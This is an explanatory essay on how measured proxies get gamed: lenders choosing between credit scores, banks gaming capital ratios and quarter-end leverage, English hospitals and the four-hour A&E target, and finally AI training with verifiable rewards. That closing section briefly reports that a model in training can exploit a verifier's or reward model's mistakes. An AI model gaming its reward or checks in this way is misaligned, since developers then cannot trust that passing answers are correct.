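In October 2022 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, approved two newer scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. The three national credit bureaus set up the company behind VantageScore to compete with FICO. The agency planned to make lenders supply both scores for every loan, but in July 2025 it announced that lenders could instead choose between VantageScore 4.0 and the older FICO score. In November 2025 Fannie Mae dropped its minimum score of 620 for loans assessed by its underwriting software, which weighs many other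 risk factors.

Competition may lower the price of scores, and a newer score may predict default better. But lenders may use whichever score makes a loan look safer. Suppose two scores are equally good, and each differs from a borrower's true creditworthiness by a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the errors are independent, always taking the higher score adds about 11 points on average. The real errors are probably correlated, because both scores draw on the same credit files. If the correlation were 0.75, the average gain would be about 6 points.

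If a buyer subtracted the average gain from every score, it would still overestimate the creditworthiness of people whose two scores differ most, because their gain is largest. Requiring both scores, as the 2022 plan did, would prevent this, though lenders would have to pay for two. Making each lender use one score for all its loans would also stop it from choosing borrower by borrower, but lenders could still pick the score that tends to be higher for their usual customers.

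## Bank capital: one plain ratio against detailed risk models

A bank that keeps its loans needs capital to absorb the losses when borrowers default. *Capital* is funding that the bank never has to repay, mostly shareholders' money and past profits. A bank with assets worth €100 billion and debts of €96 billion has €4 billion of capital, so it can lose 4 per cent of its assets and still repay everyone it owes. Without regulation, banks tend to hold less capital than would be best for society, because deposit insurance and the hope of a government rescue let them borrow cheaply even when they take large risks. Regulators therefore set minimum levels.

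The regulators' goal is banks that can survive bad times, and they use two ratios as proxies. The *leverage ratio* counts every asset at its full value:

leverage ratio = capital ÷ total exposure

Total exposure means all the bank's assets plus items such as guarantees that do not appear on its balance sheet. The minimum is 3 per cent, as The DESK's *BIS targets liquidity cliff in repo* explains, under standards from the Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and supervisors. The *risk-weighted ratio* counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones:

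risk-weighted ratio = capital ÷ sum of (risk weight × asset)

The basic minimum for capital is 8 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, fixed five risk weights, between 0 and 100 per cent, for categories of assets. Critics soon pointed out that a bank could earn more without holding extra capital by choosing the riskiest loans within each category. The second agreement, Basel II, therefore let banks calculate weights with their own statistical models if supervisors approved them.

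### One balance sheet under two rules

Suppose the bank has €40 billion of government bonds weighted at 0, €30 billion of home loans weighted at 50 per cent and €30 billion of business loans weighted at 100 per cent. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 15 + 30 = €45 billion. The table shows how three separate changes would affect its ratios if its capital stayed at €4 billion. We ignore slight differences in how the real rules define capital.

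| Balance sheet | Leverage ratio (minimum 3%) | Risk-weighted ratio (minimum 8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Replace €30 billion of bonds with business loans | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Borrow €60 billion and buy bonds | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Lower the weight on business loans to 24 per cent | 4.0% | 18.0% |

Replacing bonds with business loans makes a bank riskier but leaves its leverage ratio unchanged. The leverage rule requires €3 of capital for €100 of any asset, so a bank that is short of capital has a reason to buy the assets that pay most. The risk-weighted rule prevents the swap because it requires €8 of capital for €100 of business loans and none for €100 of bonds.

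Buying more bonds with borrowed money doesn't change the risk-weighted ratio, so without a leverage rule the bank could keep buying them for as long as anyone would lend to it. But after borrowing €60 billion, it would lose all its capital if its assets fell by 2.5 per cent, and government bonds can easily fall that far when interest rates rise.

The last row shows how a model can change the ratio. Under Basel II, the weight on a business loan depends mainly on the bank's estimate of the chance that the borrower will default within a year. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) calculate in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* that €100 of unsecured loans requires about €1.90 of capital if that chance is 0.06 per cent and €6.10 if it is 0.53 per cent. The lower capital figure corresponds to a weight of 24 per cent. A bank that uses this weight doubles its risk-weighted ratio without selling a loan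 or raising any money. The higher ratio is justified if the bank's estimate is accurate, but the regulator has to be able to tell whether it is.

### The dog and the frisbee

The best-known case for a simple rule is *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech by two Bank of England officials, Haldane and Madouros (2012). A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros argue that simple rules also work better in banking, because nobody knows the true probabilities and there are too few past crises to estimate them from.

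The first Basel agreement was 30 pages long, and the third, in 2010, was 616. "The Dog and the Frisbee", a 2012 paper by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros, estimates that a large bank's models could contain several million parameters, while a typical credit model uses 20 to 30 years of data, barely one cycle of boom and crisis. With so many parameters and so little data, a model fits accidents of the past as if they were lasting patterns. In one of the paper's simulations of forecasting how much an asset's price will vary, even an analyst who knew the correct form of the model would need about 400 years of daily prices before it beat a much simpler one.

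Haldane and Madouros also argue that complexity makes gaming easier, because outsiders cannot compare thousands of weights across banks. This gives banks "near-limitless scope for arbitrage". Kwak (2012) summarises the opposing view, that a complicated world needs complicated rules.

Haldane and Madouros compared the ratios by taking banks' figures from the end of 2006 and checking which banks failed in the crisis that followed. One sample was about 100 global banks, each with more than $100 billion in assets. A bank in this sample counted as failed if it needed government intervention or went into resolution, the official process for winding up or restructuring a bank. The other sample was about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, which counted as failed if they entered receivership. The table gives coefficients from regressions of failure on one ratio at a time, with standard errors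 in brackets. A negative coefficient means that banks with a higher ratio were less likely to fail.

| | Large global banks | American banks |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 37 | 442 |
| Leverage ratio | −0.37 (0.13) | −0.01 (0.01) |
| Risk-weighted ratio | −0.16 (0.11) | −0.06 (0.01) |

Among the global banks, we calculate that each extra percentage point on the leverage ratio was associated with about 31 per cent lower odds of failure. The failed banks' average leverage ratio was 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors'. The risk-weighted ratio had no statistically clear link with failure. In a subset of 45 banks, the leverage ratio also fitted the pattern of failures much better than the risk-weighted ratio did, scoring 0.177 against 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1.

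Among the American banks, by contrast, only the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. One is that small banks have simpler loans, whose risk may be easier to measure. The other is that the United States already had a leverage rule, which may have encouraged banks to buy riskier assets. That would be an example of Goodhart's law. A further regression fits the second explanation. Among American banks with the same risk-weighted ratio, those with a higher leverage ratio failed more often, and they must have had riskier assets according to the official weights. The regression doesn't show that the leverage rule led them to buy those assets.

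There was no international leverage rule before the crisis, so most large banks had little reason to manipulate their leverage ratios, but they had been managing their risk-weighted ratios for years. The global comparison was therefore between a signal that few banks had tried to game and one that had long been a target, much like Campbell's census and vote counts. It is good evidence that the risk weights had failed, but weaker evidence that the leverage ratio would predict as well once regulators enforced it.

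Haldane and Madouros accept the Goodhart objection, and they recommend giving the two ratios more equal standing instead of abolishing one. They also thought a 3 per cent leverage ratio was too low. A ratio of about 4 per cent would have best separated the banks that failed from those that survived, and protecting the largest banks from failure in that crisis would have required more than 7 per cent.

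### What German banks reported and what they charged

Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, and 45 of the 1,603 banks that Behn and colleagues studied chose to use their own models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank could have some loans under a model and others still under the standard approach, where the regulator fixed the risk weights. The bank reported an estimated chance of default for both kinds of loan, but the estimate affected its capital requirement only for loans under a model.

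Behn and colleagues compared about 297,000 yearly records of business loans at these 45 banks from 2008 to 2012. For loans under the standard approach, they calculated the risk weight that the model formula would have given, so the two weights in the table are comparable.

| Average | Standard approach | Banks' own models |
|---|---|---|
| Reported chance of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate | 2.2% | 2.6% |
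| Risk weight by the model formula | 59% | 49% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The loans with lower estimated risk defaulted more often. The recession that began in 2008 does not seem to fully explain this. A model fitted to better years would underestimate defaults at first, but the gap lasted through the recovery, and the same banks' estimates for loans under the standard approach were about right in 2008 and too high afterwards.

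Differences between borrowers can't explain the gap either. The chance of default depends on the firm, not the particular loan, so two banks lending to the same firm should report about the same figure. Behn and colleagues looked at firms that had loans under both approaches in the same year. Banks reported a chance of default 22 to 29 per cent lower for loans under a model. For a typical firm, this reduced required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

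The underestimates were largest where they saved the most capital. The formula is steepest for very safe borrowers, so a small cut in the estimated chance of default lowers the requirement a lot. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average chance of default of 0.06 per cent, but 0.53 per cent of the loans defaulted. In the quarter with the highest estimates, actual defaults were about 1.2 times the reported figure. Banks with less capital also reported lower figures than other banks for the same firm in the same year. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

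The gap between reported and actual defaults was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Banks do not seem to have gone back and lowered the estimates for existing borrowers, which supervisors might have noticed. Behn and colleagues suggest that loan officers may have left unfavourable soft information out of their estimates, much as American mortgage lenders stopped collecting it.

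Competition could produce the same pattern even if every bank was honest. When several banks compete for a borrower, the one whose model gives the lowest estimate of risk will tend to offer the best terms and win the loan. The new loans under models would then be the ones whose risk the models had underestimated. Interest rates suggest that this is not the full explanation. Banks charged more for loans under models, including when they lent to the same firm in the same year, so they seem to have known that these loans were riskier. Supervisors did not see the interest rates. The researchers had to infer them from loan balances and firms' interest payments, and could do so for only about 12,000 records, so this evidence is weaker than the default figures. The researchers do not accuse the banks of fraud.

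The models under which banks underreported risk were better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default, because supervisors had approved the best models first. A model can rank borrowers well by risk and still underestimate the risk of all of them, so a supervisor who checked only the ranking would have missed the underreporting.

### Shrinking for the last day of the quarter

The leverage ratio uses no risk estimates, but banks can still improve it temporarily. Many banks trade in *repos*, short-term loans in which the borrower sells bonds and agrees to buy them back, often the next day. A bank can borrow cash through one repo and lend it through another, which adds to both its debts and its assets. If the bank in the example has an extra €50 billion of such loans for most of the quarter, its leverage ratio is 4 ÷ 150, or 2.7 per cent. If the rule uses only the ratio on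 the last day of the quarter, the bank can close the loans just before then, report 4 per cent and start again a few days later.

Large banks do this on a big scale. *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, a European Central Bank working paper, examined 36 large euro-area banks between 2016 and 2021. The banks reduced their repos by about 12.5 per cent before quarter-end and by up to 25 per cent before year-end. The repos fell because the banks wanted fewer of them, not because lenders withdrew. According to Finadium's account of research at the Bank for International Settlements, euro-area banks' quarter-end reductions in the American market rose from about $35 billion in early 2015, when the banks began to disclose leverage ratios, to more than $145 billion.

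Not all of this is a response to the leverage rule. According to Crane Data, foreign-owned dealers in the United States had been cutting one important type of repo borrowing by about 10 per cent at each quarter-end since July 2008, long before those disclosures began. The very largest banks also have reason to look small at the end of the year because they face a capital surcharge that depends partly on their size.

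Defining the signal as the average leverage ratio over the quarter would remove most of the benefit of briefly closing repos. If the bank in the example closed its extra repos for five days out of 90, its average ratio would still be 2.7 per cent. It would have to stay smaller for much longer or raise capital. The formula would be just as plain, but regulators would need daily figures.

Moving into riskier assets is harder to prevent, because the bank then reports its total exposure truthfully. The risk-weighted rule limits how far it can go. Suppose a bank with €160 billion of assets, €45 billion of risk-weighted assets and €4 billion of capital has to raise €0.8 billion to meet the 3 per cent minimum. To recover some of the cost, it sells bonds and buys business loans. The risk-weighted rule allows it up to €60 billion of risk-weighted assets with €4.8 billion of capital, so it can switch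 at most €15 billion. The extra capital would cover losses of up to about 5.3 per cent on those loans. The leverage rule can therefore make a bank safer even when it leads the bank to hold riskier assets.

Balke (2019), in *Leverage Ratio*, uses data on banks' large short-term deposits and finds that the leverage rule was generally effective in preventing an excessive build-up of debt. But European banks that were close to the minimum, and more constrained by the leverage rule than by the risk-weighted one, shrank considerably at the end of the quarter by repaying deposits and reducing their loans. This evidence concerns borrowing and does not show whether the same banks also chose riskier assets.

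### Why regulators use both, and why they added a floor

In the example, each ratio catches something the other misses. The leverage rule stops the bank from borrowing without limit to buy bonds, and the risk-weighted rule stops it from filling its balance sheet with business loans. To raise both ratios honestly with the same capital, a bank has to reduce its risky assets without replacing them, which is what a regulator would want.

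A bank can still get past both rules by combining two tricks. Suppose it replaces €30 billion of bonds with business loans and reports a chance of default on its business loans low enough to give them a risk weight of 24 per cent. This doubles its business loans to €60 billion, but its risk-weighted assets are only €29.4 billion. Its leverage ratio is still 4 per cent, and its risk-weighted ratio is 13.6 per cent.

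The Basel Committee's answer, in the 2017 package that completed Basel III, was an *output floor*. A bank that uses models must also work out its risk-weighted assets with the regulator's standard weights, and then apply

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (model result) and (72.5% × standard result)

For this bank the standard result is €75 billion, so the floor is €54.4 billion. Its risk-weighted ratio falls to 7.4 per cent, below the minimum. The European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025. The same package sets a lower limit on the estimated chance of default, which matters most for the very safe borrowers whose risk German banks had underestimated most.

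The floor limits what a bank can gain from optimistic estimates but doesn't remove the gain. The bank in the first table starts with risk-weighted assets of €45 billion and could still cut them to €32.6 billion before reaching the floor. Haldane and Madouros preferred to take the models out of the calculation. They objected in 2012 that floors do little to simplify the rules, since banks keep their models and supervisors still have to check them.

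### Loosening the rules in the United States

American regulators weakened the leverage rule in November 2025, effective April 2026. The eight largest banking groups had needed a buffer of 2 per cent on top of the 3 per cent minimum. The new buffer is half of a surcharge that reflects how much damage the group's failure would do to the financial system. A group with a surcharge of 2 per cent now needs a leverage ratio of 4 per cent instead of 5. ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies approve revised supplementary leverage ratio standards for largest banks* (2025) reports a 1 per cent cap on the buffer for the groups' subsidiary banks.

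The agencies said they changed the old rule because it discouraged low-risk business such as trading US government bonds (Federal Reserve, *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards*, 2025). At 5 per cent, a banking group needed $500 million of capital to hold another $10 billion of those bonds, although their risk weight is zero. A bank limited by the leverage ratio has a reason to turn that business away, and buyers and sellers of government bonds may then struggle to trade in a crisis. FindKnowDo's *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements* reports that Greg Baer, head of the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, welcomed the change because a "risk-insensitive" ratio would no longer be the binding requirement.

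Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, voted against the final rule. In his dissent, *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (Barr, 2025), he calculates that required capital would fall by 28 per cent, or $219 billion, at the subsidiary banks, but by only 1.4 per cent for whole groups, because the risk-weighted rules still limit them. He doubts that the government bond market will benefit much, because most trading takes place in other subsidiaries and groups could pay the freed capital to shareholders or use it for more profitable business. Any extra room they use up in normal times will also be unavailable in a crisis.

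Barr also argues that a lower leverage requirement gives banks more reason to game their risk weights, and that the largest groups have consistently been reducing their risk-weighted assets relative to total assets. The example shows that the incentive exists, because understating risk lowers a bank's required capital only until the leverage requirement becomes the higher requirement. The evidence that banks have acted on it is weaker, since Barr gives no figures and the ratio would also fall if banks had bought more safe assets.

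Both sides accept that some rule has to bind, but they disagree about which mistake is worse. A strict leverage ratio mainly penalises safe assets if risk weights are roughly right, but it may be the only limit that works if banks can push the weights down. Barr would have accepted a much smaller cut in the leverage ratio if regulators had tightened the risk-weighted rules at the same time.

In March 2026 the regulators also proposed new risk-weighted rules. The largest banks now make two calculations, one with standard weights and one with their own models. Roundtable Weekly's *Federal Regulators Release Revised Basel III Endgame Proposal* (2026) reports that a single approach would replace both, and Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) describes it as an expanded version of the standard one. A bank can't lower a standard weight by changing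 its own estimate, so the proposal would remove the kind of gaming that Behn and colleagues found in Germany. Banks could still look for the riskiest loans within each category, as critics of the 1988 rules had warned.

The proposal would also lower capital requirements. Combined with two related proposals and planned changes to the Federal Reserve's stress tests, it would cut them by 4.8 per cent for the largest banks and 7.8 per cent for smaller ones, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. A 2023 draft would have raised them by up to 20 per cent. Barr voted against these proposals too, this time as the only dissenter on the Federal Reserve's board. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the board's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that regulators expected to finish the Basel rules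 before the end of the year.

The workings of the stress tests are becoming more public. The tests estimate how much capital each large bank would lose in a severe recession, and the result affects how much it must hold. Kyle Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Federal Reserve decided in September 2026 to invite public comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years. Disclosure lets outside experts find mistakes in the models, but it also lets banks search for risky assets on which the models predict small losses.

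## The four-hour target in English emergency departments

Since 2004, hospitals in England have had to admit, transfer or discharge a set share of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The target distorted doctors' decisions and some hospitals gamed it, but the most detailed study of its effects concludes that it also saved lives.

The target applied to 98 per cent of patients at first and to 95 per cent from 2010. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) describes the pressure on hospitals to meet it. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the 95 per cent mark in any week was fined about $300 for each patient who had stayed more than four hours, which was more than twice what it earned from an average emergency patient. Computer screens changed colour when a patient had waited a set time, such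 as three hours, and most departments employed someone to watch the clock.

### The rush before the limit

In 2007–08, departments typically dealt with 6 per cent of their patients in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit, according to Straight Statistics' *Whiling away the hours in A&E*. (A&E, or accident and emergency, is the British name for an emergency department.) In nine trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, the figure was 9 per cent or more. About 73 per cent of patients left within three hours. We calculate that about 4 per cent would have left in each ten minutes of the fourth hour if hospitals had just met the 98 per cent target and patients had left at an even rate during that hour.

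Gruber and colleagues examined the records of 24.7 million visits between 2011 and 2013 and found a very large spike in waits just before four hours. The spike is visible without a density test like the one used for Colombia's poverty scores. Waits at a large hospital in California showed no such spike.

Admissions also rose sharply near the four-hour limit. Straight Statistics suggests that doctors who were unsure whether a patient could safely go home chose admission as the deadline approached. Hospitals earned more by admitting a patient for one night than by treating the same patient in A&E, which may also have contributed to the rise.

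### Gaming in ambulances and hospitals

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reviewed how English health organisations responded to targets up to 2004. From 2001 the government published a star rating for each trust, based largely on a few key targets, and managers of badly rated trusts risked dismissal.

A target set in 1996 required ambulance services to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies (Category A calls) within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some services managed only 40 per cent. After this became a key target in the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent.

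Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In unaltered records, the number of responses falls unevenly as response time increases. Altered records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine minutes. Services also differed in when they started the clock and which calls they put in Category A. The share of emergency calls in that category ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent.

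The table lists this and other practices that Bevan and Hood describe, with the evidence for each.

| Practice | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Altering ambulance response times | Inspectors' findings in a third of ambulance trusts | Share of calls affected |
| Moving ambulance depots from rural to urban areas | Strong allegations about some trusts | Whether the target was the reason |
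| Adding A&E staff and cancelling operations while the government measured waits | Surveys by the British Medical Association | Number of patients affected |
| Keeping patients in ambulances outside A&E so that the clock did not start | Inspectors' reports | How often it delayed other emergencies |
| Putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds | Inspection of one trust | Whether other trusts did it |
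| Wrongly adjusting waiting lists for planned care | Nine trusts and nearly 6,000 patient records; later, deliberate misreporting at 3 of 41 trusts checked | How many of the first nine acted deliberately |
| Delaying follow-up eye appointments to meet a target for new patients | Incident forms at one hospital, where 25 patients lost their vision over two years | How common this was elsewhere |

The eye clinic is the clearest case of harm, though its figures for new patients could have been accurate. Follow-up appointments did not count towards the target, so the hospital could sacrifice them, like the missing attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Bringing in extra A&E staff, by contrast, probably did shorten waits while it lasted, much as banks do shrink for the last day of the quarter. Such temporary efforts are worthwhile when hospitals know the measurement period in advance,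 as with the national monitoring week of March 2003 that Munro, Mason and Nicholl (2006) studied in *Effectiveness of measures to reduce emergency department waiting times*.

Most of this evidence came from isolated inspections and surveys. Trusts supplied much of the data that determined their own ratings, and no organisation systematically audited it. Bevan and Hood therefore could not say how much of the reported improvement was real. They recommend regular audits and some unpredictability in how inspectors check performance. A hospital could know the standard but not the details of the next check, just as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is on.

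Patients' own accounts suggest that at least some of the improvement in A&E was real. In a 2004/05 survey, 77 per cent of patients said they had spent less than four hours there, up from 69 per cent two years earlier, though the official figure for 2004/05 was 96 per cent.

### Estimating what would have happened without the target

Gruber and colleagues estimated the target's effect from the shape of the spike because the usual comparisons were impossible. The target applied to every hospital in England, so they could not compare hospitals with and without it. Nobody had collected systematic data on waits before it began, so they could not compare the same hospitals before and after.

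The researchers counted how many patients left in each ten-minute period after arrival and assumed that the target affected only those who left between 180 and 400 minutes. As in other studies of bunching, they fitted a smooth curve to the counts outside that range to estimate how many patients would have left at each point without the target. They chose 180 minutes by eye and set the upper end so that the extra departures before four hours equalled the missing departures afterwards.

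By this estimate, the target shortened the average visit by 7 minutes. The reduction was 21 minutes for patients in the affected range and 59 minutes for those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours.

Estimates of the target's effect on deaths must account for the fact that patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. Suppose that without the target 2,000 patients would leave in the hour before the four-hour limit, and 50 of them (2.5 per cent) would die within 30 days. Another 1,000 would leave after the limit, and 37 of them (3.7 per cent) would die. If the target moves the second group into the earlier hour without changing anyone's health, 87 of the 3,000 patients will die, or 2.9 per cent. If only 75 die, the target has prevented 12 deaths. The death rate in that hour would then be 2.5 per cent with or without the target, so comparing the two rates would miss the benefit.

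We made up the two groups, but the totals match the study, which expected a death rate of 2.9 per cent and found one about 0.4 points lower. In general,

expected rate = (share not moved × their rate) + (share moved × their rate)

The table shows the results for patients who left in the hour before the limit. Gruber and colleagues estimated the two rates on the right by fitting a curve to outcomes at other waiting times, and did the same for admissions, tests and costs.

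| Outcome | Expected | Estimated effect of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to hospital | 37.9% | +4.6 percentage points |
| Tests in A&E, per patient | 2.37 | +0.11 |
| Cost of care over 30 days | $2,607 | +$129 |
| Died within 30 days | 2.9% | −0.4 points |
| Died within 90 days | 4.8% | −0.4 points |
| Died within a year | 9.0% | −0.3 points |

Deaths within 30 days were 14 per cent lower than expected, which Gruber and colleagues estimate meant about 17,800 more survivors in 2012/13. Deaths within a year were only 3 per cent lower, and that estimate is not clearly different from zero. The journal version, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023), reports the same 21-minute and 14 per cent effects.

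The extra admissions look like gaming. Patients had no clear increase in procedures or days in hospital, and Gruber and colleagues conclude that hospitals made many of these admissions to meet the four-hour target. The extra admissions still cost the government money, because it pays hospitals for each one. If each prevented death added one year of life, the cost was about $43,000 per year gained, close to the most that Britain normally accepted for a treatment.

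### Faster care or more admissions?

The extra admissions might have saved lives even though they involved little treatment. To separate their effect from that of shorter waits, Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients for whom the target had changed only admissions or only waiting times.

Across 36 types of diagnosis, the target shortened waits most for the most serious conditions, and deaths from these conditions also fell most. But the target did not increase admissions for them any more than for other conditions. On days when hospital wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but shortened waits by about as much as usual and reduced deaths by at least as much. Both comparisons suggest that deaths fell because of faster care rather than extra admissions.

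The causes of death fit this explanation. Deaths from strokes and lung diseases fell, while deaths from cancer, where an hour's delay in A&E should matter much less, did not clearly change. About half of the time saved came from starting treatment sooner. Most of the rest came from shorter treatment in A&E, which let patients who needed a specialist see one earlier. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers say that these comparisons strongly suggest a mechanism but are not causal evidence.

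### Why a spike does not prove harm

The spike at four hours would look the same if staff recorded false times, moved patients to a ward bed just to stop the clock, or got them to the right doctor sooner. False times would not help patients, while the other responses could help or harm them.

Gruber and colleagues looked for false times by checking the last digit of each recorded wait. Real waits should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, while people who invent times tend to favour some digits. Fewer than 1 per cent of records looked wrong. A careful forger could pass this test, but many hospitals narrowly missed the target and paid fines, which they could have avoided if falsifying times had been easy.

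To show that the target harmed patients, a researcher would need an independent measure of their health, such as national death records, and an estimate of how similar patients would have fared without it. The best design would be to introduce the target in randomly chosen hospitals at different times, and to also track people whose care doesn't count towards it, such as those waiting for an ambulance or a follow-up appointment.

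Researchers in Australia linked records from 16 hospitals before and after several states adopted a four-hour rule. Open Forum reports that overcrowding fell but that the effect on deaths within 30 days remained unsettled, which is a reason not to assume that every four-hour limit saves lives.

### Doubts about the estimate

The estimated fall in deaths depends on which patients the staff hurried. Suppose the staff in the example had hurried healthier patients from among those on course to stay past four hours, so that 25 of the 1,000 would have died anyway instead of 37. The expected number of deaths would then be 75, and the target would have saved no lives.

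Gruber and colleagues tested for this using characteristics that the target could not have changed. The hurried patients were similar to the others in age and in the share who came by ambulance. Their medical histories were slightly worse, which would make the estimated benefit too small. Their predicted risk of death, based on all these characteristics, was also about as expected. However, the prediction explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in deaths, so doctors could have been responding to signs of illness that the records omit.

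The researchers reply that doctors had little opportunity to choose between patients. On average, only three or four patients in a department were approaching the limit at any time, and about as many doctors were on duty. Delays might still have followed a pattern. *Who breaches the four-hour emergency department wait time target?*, a study of about 374,000 visits to one Oxford hospital, found that patients who arrived at night or on a Monday were among the most likely to stay more than four hours. The researchers' tests of patients' characteristics did not include arrival time.

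The method also assumes that the target did not affect anyone who left within three hours. If doctors neglected these patients to deal with someone who had been there for three hours and fifty minutes, the study would not detect the harm. Gruber and colleagues found that when more patients were close to the limit, new arrivals who were likely to need three to four hours waited longer, but those likely to leave sooner did not. The target therefore made some patients wait longer for the sake of others, but apparently only within the range that the study covers.

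The calculation leaves out some possible effects. The curve holds staffing and equipment constant, so it measures the effect of the deadline on a department already organised around it, not the effect of the whole policy since 2004. The data also begin when a patient reaches A&E, so they would not include someone who died at home because the nearest ambulance was queuing outside a hospital.

### The target in 2026

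English hospitals as a group have not met the 95 per cent target since July 2015, according to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?*. In 2019 NHS England, which runs the health service, proposed replacing the target with several measures, including the average time patients spend in A&E. An average gives staff a reason to hurry every patient, even one who has already waited five hours. But the government kept the target. HSJ, a magazine for health managers, reported that ministers and senior officials thought the alternatives were too confusing for patients and for holding the service to account. A study linking long waits to more deaths had also alarmed them.

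The government then set an interim goal of 78 per cent by March 2026. The figure was 72.5 per cent in January (The Independent, *What the latest NHS hospital figures for England show*, 2026) and 77.1 per cent in March, just short of the goal but the best since July 2021 (NHS England, *March was busiest month ever for A&Es amid meningitis outbreak*, 2026). Demand has kept growing, and October 2026 was the busiest month on record, with more than 2.5 million visits (NHS England, *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand*, 2026).

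Very long waits have been getting worse. In January 2026, 71,517 people waited more than 12 hours for a bed after a doctor decided to admit them, the most since records began in 2010. The four-hour target gives staff little reason to hurry once a patient has waited more than four hours, but a shortage of beds could also explain these waits. NHS England's *Ominous signs of winter pressure growing* (2026) reports that 94.9 per cent of adult acute beds were full in September, and that about 13,600 patients a day were still in hospital despite being well enough to leave.

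The government began publishing results for individual hospitals in November 2025. The Independent's *NHS hospital performance in England* (2025) reports that the results ranged from 29.0 per cent at Kingston Hospital to 96.7 per cent at Moorfields Eye Hospital. An eye hospital treats very different emergencies from a general hospital, so a league table of these figures would partly reflect which patients each hospital treats.

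The last-minute rush continued after hospitals stopped meeting the four-hour target. Patient Safety Learning's *'Four-hour rush' continuing at top A&Es* summarises an HSJ analysis from shortly after the government decided to keep the target. Many trusts, including some of the best performers, were still treating large numbers of patients in the final ten minutes before the limit.

More recent evidence of how hospitals improve their figures comes from the separate waiting list for planned treatment. In The Independent's *NHS waiting list falls to lowest level in almost three years* (2026), Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, says that much of the recent fall probably did not come from treating more people. She gives "data cleaning" as one example. Removing people who no longer need treatment makes a list more accurate, but it can also make hospitals seem to provide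 more care than they do.

The estimate of lives saved comes from years when about 95 per cent of patients left the department within four hours. About a quarter now stay longer, so staff have many more patients to choose from when they decide whom to hurry. The quickest way to raise the percentage may be to speed up care for people with minor problems, who have the least to gain from it.

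## Checking an AI model's answers by fixed rules or by another model

Training an AI model can optimize a proxy far harder than hospital managers optimize a waiting time. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model answers many problems, a verifier checks each answer, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that pass. The goal is a model that solves problems correctly, and the proxy is the share of its answers that the verifier accepts. The verifier may apply fixed rules or be another AI model, and training can exploit the mistakes of either.

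### How an answer earns a reward

Developers start with mathematics problems whose answers they know, or with programming tasks that come with tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, say eight. The verifier compares each final answer with the key, or runs the code against the tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. A common training method then compares each reward with the others for the same problem:

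advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of the eight answers pass, the average score is 0.25, so each passing answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training then makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

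DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used rule-based rewards for tasks such as mathematics and code when it trained R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. In its paper on R1, the company explains that the model being trained may exploit a learned reward model during large-scale training, and that retraining the reward model would take extra computing resources and complicate the process.

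### Right answers that the rules reject

A verifier can wrongly accept an incorrect answer (a *false positive*) or wrongly reject a correct one (a *false negative*). *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are right, and *recall* is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts. If 50 of 100 answers are right and a verifier accepts 43 of them and no wrong answers, its precision is 100 per cent and its recall is 86 per cent.

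Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based verifiers on answers from a strong open model. The problems came from four mathematics training datasets, and the researchers later added a dataset covering subjects such as physics and finance. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge which answers really matched the key, and its judgments agreed closely with those of two human readers on a sample of 1,000. We averaged the mathematics figures across the four datasets.

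| Rule-based verifier | Recall, mathematics | Recall, science |
|---|---|---|
| Verl (mostly compares text) | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 92% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 93% | 47% |

All three rule-based verifiers had a precision of about 99 per cent or more on mathematics. Huang and colleagues give the average recall as 86 per cent, but only the simplest verifier had recall that low. The rules typically failed when a correct answer was written in a different form from the answer key. One verifier rejected an angle of 45° because the key gave it as π/4.

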